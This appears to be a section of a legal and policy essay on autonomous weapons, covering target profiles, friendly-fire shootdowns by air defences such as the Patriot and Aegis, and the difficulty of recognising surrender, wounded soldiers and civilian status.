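How much the commander gains by destroying the radar depends on the raid. The ICRC accepts that when strikes on radars are part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, the attacker may assess each strike's advantage in light of the whole attack. During the raid, a gap in radar coverage may save several aircraft. If the air force cancels the raid an hour after the munitions take off, destroying the radar gains the commander much less, but the strike still endangers the thirty patients.

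Besides harm to the patients, an attacker must count foreseeable indirect effects, such as people going untreated while the clinic is closed. Gill and colleagues take this view, citing the British military lawyer William Boothby in support. Dinstein notes that when the American-led coalition attacked Iraq's power grid in 1991, the water supply broke down because electric pumps had stopped. He still regards the grid as a lawful target. That can be correct even though the loss of water counts as harm, because whether an object is a lawful target is a separate question from how much harm attacking it would cause.

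Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature makes no difference to the risk to the clinic. Before launch, the commander does not know that one of the four radars will stop beside it. The ICRC requires every possible strike to be lawful, so it is not enough that the other three radars are in open fields. If a radar might plausibly stop beside the clinic, and the harm there would be excessive, he has to keep the munitions away from that area or use a weapon that lets someone look first. An operator with a camera might see the clinic and wait for the radar to move on.

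The ICRC acknowledges that difficulties remain even when a predictable weapon strikes only objects, which is one reason it would also confine such weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects. That restriction would deal with the clinic, and with much of the truck problem, since a truck in an area that really contains no civilian vehicles is unlikely to be carrying a family. The by-nature limit therefore matters most when a commander wrongly believes that civilians are absent. If a family drives into the area by mistake, a weapon restricted to tanks will probably not strike their truck.

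### How much judgment is left

We can now order the first four test cases by how much is left to judge once the type of target is fixed, from least to most.

| Target | What its type settles | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile | Its contribution and, when it is heading for the ship, the advantage of stopping it | Whether anything else in the air could match the profile or cross the line of fire |
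| Crewed radar | Its contribution and usually some advantage | Where it is, whether civilians rely on it, and how much its loss matters that day |
| Tank | Its contribution and usually some advantage | Whose it is, whether it still works, whether the match is really an ambulance, and what is beside the road |
| Fighters' pickup truck | Almost nothing | Whether fighters are using it at that moment, and what is near it |

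The advantage of striking the missile is as clear as it will ever be, because the ship may sink otherwise. An officer deciding at the time would have a few seconds and much the same radar picture, so the crew loses little by deciding in advance.

The radar comes before the tank because its signal shows both what type it is and that it is working. Many radars also stay in one place for long periods, which lets a commander study the surroundings. Tanks move through villages, change hands and break down. The order is not fixed, though. A radar that guides airliners, or one that has stopped beside a clinic, may require more thought than a column of tanks in a desert. (For both, there is also the possibility that the crew is wounded or trying to surrender.)

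The pickup truck differs from the tank much more than the tank differs from the radar. A commander can answer most of the questions about a tank by choosing the area and hour carefully and finding out where his own forces are. For the truck, he would also have to know who will be driving it when the weapon arrives and why they will be driving it.

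## Errors by weapons aimed at military objects

Firing at an anti-ship missile requires less judgement than any other test case, and navies have used weapons that fire on preset criteria against such missiles for more than forty years. Even in this easy case, air defences have caused accidents because crews and their computers mistook fighters for missiles, or airliners for warplanes. In most of these accidents a person decided to fire, so autonomy alone is not to blame.

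### How the weapons classify a target

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes the sequence that air defences usually follow. A radar detects an object, and a computer works out its course and speed. The computer compares these with the zones in which the weapon may fire and, on some systems, sends a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically (identification friend or foe, or IFF). In manual mode, an operator must then authorise the launch. In automatic mode, the weapon fires at whatever meets the criteria unless an operator stops it.

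Close-in systems such as the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper are a ship's last defence, with a range of about 15 kilometres. Several such systems reportedly take only about six seconds from detecting a target to firing. Lord Astor of Hever, speaking for the British Ministry of Defence in 2014, said that a human has to authorise the Phalanx to fire. But nobody can examine a target properly in six seconds, and Bode and Watts argue that at such speeds the human who is supposed to approve a shot has only a brief chance to veto it.

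Armies use similar guns to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on an expert meeting, describes one called C-RAM. Its computer receives regular updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to calculate where the gun may fire. The commander decides when to switch the system on, watches it while it runs and can switch it off. Rounds that miss self-destruct in the air, which reduces the danger to people below.

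The Patriot, an American missile system, has a much longer range and must deal with more kinds of target. Its computer sorts objects into aircraft and several types of missile by how they fly, where they came from and whether they are following the agreed air routes. According to MIT Technology Review, the operators see the results as icons on a screen. They therefore see the computer's conclusion without the evidence for it. In semi-automatic mode, the operators decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, once they have set the system to "ready", it can fire without further human action.

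The Harpy dives on any radar signal that matches its library. People make their main decisions before launch, when they choose the signals and the area. A Patriot crew, by contrast, stays with its weapon and can watch what it does. The Harpy is unusual, since the ICRC reports that operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene.

### Six aircraft

The table lists six aircraft that air defences shot down by mistake. Most of the details come from Bode and Watts. Militarnyi's *Fighter Jets Mistaken for Missiles* reports what the US Navy found about the last one.

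| Aircraft | Weapon | Mistaken for | Who or what decided to fire | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | Missiles from the cruiser USS Vincennes | Iranian F-14 fighter | The ship's captain | 290 |
| RAF Tornado, March 2003 | Patriot | Anti-radiation missile | The battery's crew, after the computer had classified the aircraft | 2 |
| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | Patriot | Incoming missile | Unclear | 1 |
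| Malaysia Airlines 17, July 2014 | Buk | Probably a Ukrainian military transport | Probably the launcher's crew, in an unknown mode | 298 |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, January 2020 | Tor-M1 | Cruise missile, according to Iran | An operator, according to Iran | 176 |
| US Navy F/A-18F, December 2024 | Missiles from the cruiser USS Gettysburg | Cruise missile | The ship's captain | 0 |

All six were false matches, although aboard the Vincennes the crew made the match, not a computer. None involved a change of status. The argument from stability would predict this, since a missile in flight doesn't become civilian. None involved incidental harm either, because the people who died were inside what the weapon hit.

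Of the 767 dead, 764 were aboard airliners. The other three were killed by their own coalition in the two Patriot accidents. The rule of distinction protects civilians, not allied forces, and a Tornado is military by nature whoever owns it. The Patriot accidents are therefore evidence about how accurate a profile is, but not examples of attacks on protected people.

### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight on 22 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew of an American Patriot battery, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the Tornado displayed on their screen as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radars, much as the Harpy does. The crew sent an IFF query, received no answer and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

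According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, the computer's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were therefore "very broad". The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the threat from Iraq.

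A narrower profile may miss a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or comes from an unusual angle, as Bode and Watts point out. But the board's proposal would have added little risk, because a battery in Kuwait did not need to recognise missiles that Iraq did not have. Narrowing the profile requires good intelligence about the enemy's weapons, and someone has to update the profile for each war.

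The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria for classifying an object as a hostile missile. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the crew had no warning of it. Technicians had checked the encrypted mode before the engines started and found it working. The battery could also have used an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft shared in Iraq, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board concluded that this omission made the accident more likely.

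Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a second profile, meant to prevent a strike. Article 36's objection to weapons that hold fire for ambulances also applies to IFF. A friendly aircraft had to prove that it was friendly, and one with a broken transmitter looked the same as an enemy aircraft.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system, and the training focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. According to a US Central Command report cited by FlightGlobal, the crew acted in "perceived self-defence" and within their rules of engagement. A person could have prevented this strike, but he had little information beyond what had led the computer to misclassify the Tornado.

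The board also listed "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, meaning that the crew was working without full contact with its headquarters, not that the machine had chosen the target. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly with that picture. It also criticised the planners for writing procedures for returning aircraft without allowing for where the Patriots were. Ivor Caplin, the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame and named the faulty IFF among several (Caplin 2004).

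### The second shootdown and the American review

According to The Register (2004), two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April as it returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Bode and Watts treat misclassification as a major factor in both shootdowns. They quote a journalist who was with Patriot batteries during the war and saw the screens show ballistic missiles where there were American aircraft or nothing at all.

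It is less clear who or what decided to fire at White. Bode and Watts say that American forces used the Patriot in automatic mode in both Gulf wars, but they don't say whether an operator ordered this launch. This may be the closest case in the table to a machine's decision.

A third shootdown nearly followed within days of the Tornado's loss, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot attacked the battery. The U.S. Army says nobody was hurt. The pilot did roughly what a Harpy does, treating a radar signal as the sign of an enemy. A munition whose library contained only Iraqi radars might not have attacked the battery.

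The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that the troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The panel also found that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had worked poorly, and that crews could not combine the Patriot's data with data from other sensors. The identification problem had already appeared in training. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as calling it "not exactly a surprise" and wondering why nobody had fixed it.

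Bode and Watts also quote the panel's finding that the Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks. In such an attack, most of the objects approaching a battery are missiles. In Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many coalition aircraft, so even a low rate of false matches could produce a large share of mistaken shots. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had weakened.

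After the shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get permission from an Air Force controller before firing. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for many years, said that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for such a request. The extra human check protected friendly aircraft but kept the Patriot from doing much of what it was built to do. A separate rule for each type of target might have limited it less, but such rules would have relied on the computer to classify targets correctly, and the Tornado's crew died because it had misclassified their aircraft.

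### When the computer may have been right

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had attacked two bases housing American troops in Iraq, the operator of an Iranian Tor-M1 air defence system fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran. Iranian air defences were on their highest alert and had received several warnings of cruise missiles. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. The operator reportedly tried to ask his superiors for permission but couldn't get through, and had about ten seconds to decide.

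Bode and Watts infer that the system was in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the computer would not have confused them. If they are right, the passengers would have been safer under the preset criteria than they were with the operator. But the evidence is thin, because it comes largely from early Iranian statements, and the Revolutionary Guards had an obvious interest in blaming one man's mistake instead of how they had organised their air defences.

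The Vincennes's shooting down of Iran Air 655 is better documented. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner's course towards the ship and its failure to answer radio warnings seemed to confirm that it was hostile. The captain heard that it was descending, although the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing. Aegis also added to the confusion by changing the airliner's track number and giving the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

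A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis system. Its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a warplane. The outcome therefore depended on how people interpreted the data, not on what the radar could detect.

The crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines 17 over eastern Ukraine probably had much less information. A Buk battery normally includes a command vehicle and a separate radar vehicle, but this launcher was operating alone. Experts whom Bode and Watts cite think its crew had no access to civilian air-traffic data and could see little more than an object at a certain height.

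### The Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, twenty-one years after the Army's Patriots hit the Tornado and White's F/A-18, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18F fighters that belonged to the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a fighter and another narrowly missed the second, according to Defense Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the American military command for the region as saying that both crew members ejected safely.

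The crew had some reason to expect cruise missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had fired drones and anti-ship missiles at the carrier's group only hours before. The Navy's investigators still blamed the captain. Task & Purpose quotes their finding that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the 152-page investigation also describes rushed training and a long history of equipment failures. The Navy's summary, which Seawaves reprints, mentions a lack of opportunities to train together.

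The Gettysburg's target was returning to its carrier, and the Tornado and White's F/A-18 were also returning from missions. This may be more than a coincidence, because returning aircraft and attacking missiles both fly towards the place that an air-defence crew is protecting. Engineers can't just remove "approaching us" from the criteria, since a missile that isn't approaching is usually less of a threat. They need another feature to distinguish returning aircraft from missiles, such as a reliable IFF reply or a return route that the crew knows.

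### What remains for the operator

Bode and Watts studied how automation has affected the people who operate air defences. They catalogued 28 systems, which at least 60 states have used. They chose the systems to cover short-range, area and ballistic-missile defences, the main producing countries, and the period from the 1970s onwards. Where data existed, they recorded how quickly each system responds and how many targets it can track and engage at once. They then examined accidents involving four systems: Aegis, the Buk, the Tor-M1 and the Patriot.

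Bode and Watts conclude that operators have gone from controlling these weapons to supervising them, in roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator may have nothing to do for hours and lose concentration, then have seconds to judge whether the computer has made a mistake. To judge this well, he has to understand how the computer classifies targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around him, and be able to question the result. More training helps, but Bode and Watts do not think it can solve the problem.

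The Patriot supports their argument well. Because the Army was confident in automation, it reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews, even though automation had made the system harder to supervise. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before such systems use lethal force. Hawley thought the Army could satisfy this requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

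The study has limits, several of which Bode and Watts acknowledge. They relied on public sources, including manufacturers' brochures, and did not watch anyone operate the weapons. A system with an automatic mode may rarely use it, and outsiders usually can't check because rules of engagement are mostly secret. The accidents are cases in which supervision failed, so they don't show how often operators correct the computer on an ordinary day. Bode and Watts conclude that operators trusted the Patriot's computer too much and the Vincennes's too little. Both conclusions are plausible, but they are easier to reach in hindsight than while operating the weapon.

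### Interceptions and missing denominators

These weapons also stop real attacks. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the Defense Science Board called the Patriot a "substantial success" in Iraq, where it appears to have shot down nine ballistic missiles. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting said Iron Dome, an Israeli system, had been almost 90% effective at intercepting its targets, though it had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats. Another speaker said C-RAM had caused no reported collateral damage in eleven years.

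Reported interception rates may be unreliable. According to official figures from the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put its success rate below 9%. The figures differed partly because an interception was counted whenever a Patriot exploded close enough to a Scud, whether or not the Scud was destroyed.

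People also make the opposite mistake of not firing when they should. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark watched an Iraqi fighter for an hour, and the captain decided not to engage. The fighter then hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. After that, the Navy gave its captains more freedom to fire, and the captain of the Vincennes was operating under the looser rules when he shot down the airliner the following year. A captain faces the same trade-off between the two errors as an engineer who sets a sensor's threshold.

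Bode and Watts report eleven Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft. This is the closest figure to an error rate, and the Army called it unacceptable. Because there were only eleven engagements, the true rate is uncertain. If each engagement carried the same independent risk, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

Even a precise figure would cover only the times a Patriot fired, not the times it let friendly aircraft pass. The Army says that 54 American and coalition batteries deployed for the war, and every friendly aircraft that passed one safely is a correct result for the profile. Two shootdowns in 20,000 such passes would be an error rate of one in 10,000. In 2,000 passes the rate would be one in 1,000, but the share of mistaken shots would still be 18%.

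Published accidents don't supply that denominator, and they are also an incomplete record of the errors. Investigators write long reports when an airliner is shot down, but a missile that misses may leave little trace. In February 2024, a German warship mistakenly fired at an uncrewed American Reaper drone over the Red Sea. According to Ubirata Online, a Brazilian news site, a radar malfunction kept the missiles from reaching the drone.

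A fair comparison would also need the error rate of crews who identify targets without a computer. It might be possible to measure this for aircraft, since crews sometimes have minutes to decide. When a missile is a few seconds from a ship, a crew without automatic defences would rarely have time to decide whether to fire.

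## Why a person's status is hard to fix in advance

A person's legal status changes much more easily than an aircraft's. A soldier can gain protection in the time it takes to drop a rifle, and a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection until he stops. None of the six aircraft that air defences shot down by mistake had changed legal status between detection and launch.

A soldier is a lawful target unless he is out of the fight, so an autonomous weapon aimed at soldiers has to detect those who are. A weapon aimed at fighters in a town has to establish before every strike that the person is taking part in the fighting, because the law otherwise protects him as a civilian. These two cases are often confused in objections to anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

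### Soldiers

An attacker may strike an enemy soldier because he belongs to the enemy's army, even if he is asleep or cooking lunch. This makes part of the weapon's task fairly easy. Sparrow (2015) suggests in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that a machine might classify any human-sized heat source as an enemy soldier if it is within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This profile would also match a farmer with a shotgun and the attacker's own infantry, so it could only work where everyone with a gun is an enemy.

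Even membership in the armed forces doesn't always make a person a lawful target. Army medics wear uniform and may carry a light weapon to defend themselves and their patients, but nobody may target them.

Lawyers also dispute whether an attacker may kill a soldier whom he could easily capture. The ICRC suggested in 2009 that sometimes he may not. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, report the critics' reply that a soldier can save his life by surrendering and that the law already forbids killing him once he has done so. This reply assumes that the attacker can recognise a surrender. If the attacker is using a weapon that can't, the soldier loses the option that, according to the critics, makes the ICRC's stricter rule unnecessary.

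### Civilians who fight

The ICRC's guidance of 2009 sets three criteria for direct participation in hostilities. Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains them in plain terms, and an act has to meet all of them:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to harm protected people or objects.
- Direct causation: the act causes that harm in one step, for example as an integral part of a specific military operation.
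- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict at the expense of another.

A civilian who drives ammunition to a gun position at the front meets the second criterion, but one who drives the same ammunition from a factory to a port does not. A civilian who shoots at soldiers to stop them from unlawfully attacking his family does not meet the third, provided he uses no more force than necessary. A sensor could record the same truck on both ammunition runs, and its data could not distinguish the gunfire of a civilian defending his family from an insurgent's.

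The time limits on participation are no easier to observe. Under the guidance, participation includes travelling to and from the attack, so a man walking home with a rifle may still be a target and may stop being one when he hides it. In organised armed groups, status under the guidance depends on function. A member whose continuous job is to fight is a target for as long as he has that job, while the group's fundraisers remain civilians unless they take part in the fighting.

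Krebsbach (2017) argues in *Totality of the Circumstances* that the ICRC gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity, so its criteria count too few acts as participation. A looser test that weighs all the circumstances together would allow more attacks. It would also be harder to turn into a target profile, because someone would have to decide how much each circumstance counts before knowing what the circumstances are.

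An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Schmitt and Thurnher say this presumption applies only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, so slight doubt is not enough. They imagine software that gives each observation a value, so that a child-sized figure lowers the likelihood that someone is a fighter and firing a weapon raises it. They admit these examples are too simple. The larger difficulty is that firing a weapon raises the likelihood equally for the insurgent and the father.

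### How a soldier surrenders

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. This includes a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, argues that the rule exists because there is no military need to attack people who have given up. He proposes a three-stage test. The soldier must perform a positive act that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight, it must be reasonable to expect the enemy to notice the offer of surrender, and the soldier must submit unconditionally to his captor. Unlike the other two stages, the second depends on who is watching and how well they can see.

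No treaty lists the acts that count as surrender. The ICRC's casebook mentions raised hands, discarded weapons, a white flag and "any other suitable fashion". According to the ICRC, which relies on Buchan's research, Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat the white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. Throwing away a rifle doesn't prove surrender either, because a soldier may do that to run faster, and a retreating soldier remains a lawful target.

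Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. A soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and to place himself in the enemy's power. He also intends the enemy to see this so plainly that missing it would be negligent. The enemy must then consider whether he is lying, because soldiers have long pretended to surrender in order to attack, although the law forbids it. A machine that accepted every raised hand would be easy to fool, because soldiers could put their hands up whenever it approached and pick up their rifles when it left.

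Sparrow wrote when computer vision was much weaker, and he considered perception a serious obstacle. Software can now track a person's limbs on video, so a weapon might well detect raised arms in good light. His point about context has held up better, because the position of a man's arms doesn't show whether he is surrendering, signalling to his platoon or climbing out of a trench.

The difficulty varies greatly with the kind of unit, as Sparrow's survey of the conventions indicates.

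| Who is surrendering | Usual signal | Difficulty for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | Raised hands, discarded weapons, a white flag, or something improvised | High, especially in towns and jungle |
| Tank crew | Turret turned to the rear, hatches open, crew on top of or beside the tank | Moderate |
| Warship | Flags and lights | Fairly low |
| Submarine | A message by underwater telephone, or surfacing with a white flag and the crew on deck | Fairly low |
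| Aircraft in flight | No agreed signal | The question hardly arises |

Crews of large machines can signal surrender in ways that a target profile could include, but infantry mostly cannot. This supports treating people and objects differently, but because of how recognisable surrender is, which has little to do with whether the target is a human being. A weapon that recognises only the shape of a tank may still miss its crew's surrender.

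### The wounded

Wounded soldiers may be harder to recognise than surrendering ones, who at least try to make themselves understood. The ICRC points out that a wounded man may be unconscious, may wave his arms incoherently because of the pain, or may move towards the enemy's lines in search of a doctor. In the last case, his movements would resemble an attacker's. An unconscious soldier may also look asleep, although the law protects unconscious soldiers and permits attacks on sleeping ones.

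Human soldiers also find it hard to tell whether someone is too badly wounded to fight, particularly at a distance. But they may have seen him fall, heard him scream, or noticed that he has not moved since a shell landed ten minutes ago. Engineers could try to give a weapon some of this information. They would then have to decide how long a person must lie still before the weapon stops treating him as a target, and the enemy would soon learn how long that is.

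A weapon that searches for people may also find protected ones more easily than others. Soldiers still fighting stay under cover, while those surrendering have to show themselves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five of the hundred soldiers in a trench have climbed out to surrender, and that a weapon detects 90% of people in the open but only 10% of those under cover. On average it will detect 4.5 of the surrendering soldiers and 9.5 of the others. If it can't recognise surrender, about a third of its strikes will be on protected people, who make up only 5% of the soldiers.

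### Ways around the problem

Sparrow considers several ways of using a weapon that recognises surrender poorly. A human could have to approve each strike, but then the weapon would no longer be autonomous, and it would be useless whenever the enemy jammed its link to the operator. Alternatively, it could attack only soldiers who are firing, since they have plainly not surrendered. Soldiers would then learn to stop firing when it was near, which might help the side using the weapon, but it could not attack troops who were moving or digging in.

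Armies could also agree on an electronic beacon that signals surrender. Sparrow thinks this is plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but not for every infantryman, let alone every insurgent. It would be worse if the beacon became the only signal that counted, because a soldier whose beacon had broken could stand in the open with his hands up and still be a target. Article 36 feared the same reversal of the burden of proof in zones cleared of civilians.

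He prefers to confine such weapons to fighting in which surrender is rare or easy to recognise, such as attacks on submerged submarines. That would exclude most uses against infantry.

A person's status can also change after a weapon is launched. A heavy torpedo may run for forty minutes, and if the crew of the target ship surrenders during that time, Sparrow considers their deaths a tragedy but not a crime. He describes a weapon used this way, at short range or against a few targets already in view, as being on a tight leash. The person who launches it can check for signs of surrender first. A weapon that searches a wide area for weeks is on a long leash, and nobody has checked whether the particular people it finds have surrendered. Sparrow admits he cannot decide whether a low enough risk would make such use acceptable.

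His hesitation is reasonable for ships, which rarely surrender, but less so for infantry, who surrender in every war and often in groups. A longer search also means the user has to foresee more surrenders before launch.

### Denying quarter

Armies may not order that there be no survivors, threaten the enemy with this, or fight on that basis. The ICRC argues that using anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise a clear surrender or an unconscious person may break this rule in some circumstances. It considers this most likely when an army uses such weapons in swarms or otherwise on a large scale, because they could be expected to strike many people who were already out of the fight.

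The argument depends on what the rule requires. If armies must preserve an opportunity to surrender, a weapon that ignores every surrender is unlawful almost anywhere infantry might surrender. If they must only avoid denying quarter on purpose, a commander could defend using the weapon by saying he didn't intend it to ignore surrenders. Sparrow leaves this question open, but notes that attackers don't normally have to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before they open fire.

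The narrower reading seems right for a single strike. A bomb dropped on a barracks gives nobody a chance to surrender, and few lawyers would call that a denial of quarter. But a commander who sends five hundred such weapons over a collapsing front knows that men there are giving up and that the weapons will kill them anyway, so his regret about the technology should not count for much.

### Bodies that don't fit the pattern

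Profiles based on movement may also misclassify people who move in unusual ways. A deaf man may not respond to a shouted warning, and someone with cerebral palsy may be unable to raise both arms or keep still. A crutch or a prosthetic limb could look like a weapon to a crude sensor. Disability advocates and researchers have raised these objections in the debate on autonomous weapons. The objections also apply to soldiers, since wounds can cause disabilities.

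Nobody has published tests of how anti-personnel weapons respond to disabled people, so the best-known example comes from road traffic. Jutta Treviranus, who directs a research centre on inclusive design in Toronto, tested models for automated vehicles on a recording of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models would have driven on and hit her. Treviranus later tested models trained on more images of people in wheelchairs, and they made the same mistake with greater confidence, apparently because they had learned how wheelchairs usually move.

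This informal test involved one unusual user, so it can't show how often such errors occur, but it illustrates why more data may not help. A system that learns what is typical can become more confident in its predictions about everyone, including people who are not typical. Human soldiers also misread disabled people, sometimes fatally, but a soldier who sees a wheelchair moving backwards can work out what is happening without having seen it before.

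### The case for allowing such weapons

Some people dispute that these difficulties justify a ban. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) challenges the claim that machines miss the cues that identify civilians and surrendering soldiers, and presents modern autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal warfare. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, made the fullest legal argument against a ban in reply to Human Rights Watch's 2012 call for one.

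Schmitt and Thurnher distinguish weapons that are always unlawful from weapons that someone uses unlawfully. They say a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers is still lawful if it can operate somewhere without endangering civilians. Their examples are an attack on a tank formation in a remote desert and an attack launched from warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. The weapon would have to stay inside the area and probably operate within a time limit, because few places are permanently free of civilians.

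Schmitt and Thurnher are right that a weapon's failure in a city doesn't make it unlawful in a desert. But they don't mention infantry in either example. Even in a desert with no civilians, a weapon aimed at infantry could hit soldiers who are wounded or want to surrender, and there are more of both the longer a battle lasts. Schmitt and Thurnher agree that the law forbids attacks on these people, but they mention surrender only in passing and don't explain how the weapon would detect it.

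Their other main argument is that the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, not perfect ones. Precautions are feasible if they are practically possible given the military and humanitarian circumstances. Schmitt and Thurnher would ask whether a reasonable human attacker, with all the information available to the weapon, would have fired.

That test has a weakness, because its result depends on what information the weapon has. A reasonable attacker who has only a heat signature may fire at a man with his hands up. Schmitt and Thurnher partly deal with this by requiring the attacker to use every sensor that would help, where feasible. They also say that an army may not choose an autonomous weapon if another available weapon would do the job equally well with less harm to civilians and no serious extra risk to its operator. This rule is demanding, but it considers only harm to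 civilians and leaves out surrendering soldiers.

Article 41 covers people whom the attacker should recognise as out of the fight. An officer fifty kilometres away can't recognise anyone, so it makes more sense to ask what he should have expected when he chose the weapon. If distance excused him, he could escape the rule by choosing a weapon that doesn't check whether people are out of the fight. This test is close to the ICRC's view that users must judge all possible strikes when they activate a weapon.

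### Artillery and the trench

The most awkward question for opponents of these weapons is why a machine should have to notice a surrender that an artillery gunner can't see. When a gunner shells a trench, somebody in it may have just raised his hands. Schmitt and Thurnher note that armies routinely attack targets beyond visual range and that nobody seriously calls the weapons they use for this unlawful in themselves.

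An artillery shell usually lands within a minute or two of being fired, at a trench someone has just chosen, often with a drone overhead. If white flags appear, the battery can stop before the next salvo. A weapon that searches for individual soldiers for several hours will encounter people whose situation nobody considered before launch. It strikes them one at a time, including those who have left the trench to surrender.

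The comparison does show that some anti-personnel uses might be no worse than shelling. For example, an army might switch on an automatic gun for two minutes while enemy infantry charge across open ground, with no civilians present and nearly everyone in view attacking. But as the charge fails, the wounded will accumulate in front of the gun, so its operator needs to watch and switch it off in time. This fits the position of the ICRC, which does not call every such strike illegal.

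### The gun on the Korean border

The closest real example is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the border between North and South Korea. News reports from 2006 onwards described it as a fixed machine gun that could detect people with cameras and heat sensors, ask them for a password and recognise raised arms as surrender. Schmitt and Thurnher mention South Korean work on autonomous ground systems for the border. The SGR-A1 has become a standard example of an anti-personnel weapon in a place without civilians.

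It is unclear whether the gun was ever used autonomously. Some reports described an automatic mode, but in 2010 a Samsung spokesman said that it could not fire without a human order. The public record contains no confirmed case in which it shot anyone without such an order.

The border has advantages as a place for such a gun. The gun stays in one place, soldiers know the ground, and everyone who approaches could use the same password and gesture. Under these conditions, surrendering is close to using Sparrow's beacon. But people live in the demilitarised zone, in the South Korean village of Daeseong-dong, and North Korean soldiers and civilians occasionally cross the border to defect. The South especially wants to avoid shooting defectors, but a defector may not know the password, and he may be unable to raise his arms if North Korean guards have wounded him.

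There is also no active fighting along the border, so someone who crosses it at night is much less likely to be an attacker than a man running towards a trench during an assault. The absence of most civilians from the zone doesn't by itself make a match with "human, approaching" good evidence of a lawful target.

### Human error under fire

People make mistakes about whom they are shooting at. In 1994 the pilots of two American F-15s flew close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, looked at them, took them for Iraqi helicopters and shot both down. Schmitt and Thurnher use this case, and the airliner shot down by the USS Vincennes, to argue that having a human make the decision is no guarantee against such mistakes. They add that a machine feels no anger and has no life to protect, so it can wait when a frightened soldier would fire.

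In a more recent case, in December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Gaza City killed three Israeli hostages who had escaped their captors. The men were shirtless, and one signalled surrender with a white cloth on a stick. Israel's chief of staff said the shootings violated the rules of engagement, according to *When White Flags Turn Red in Gaza*. The soldiers fired despite having the cues that a machine is expected to miss.

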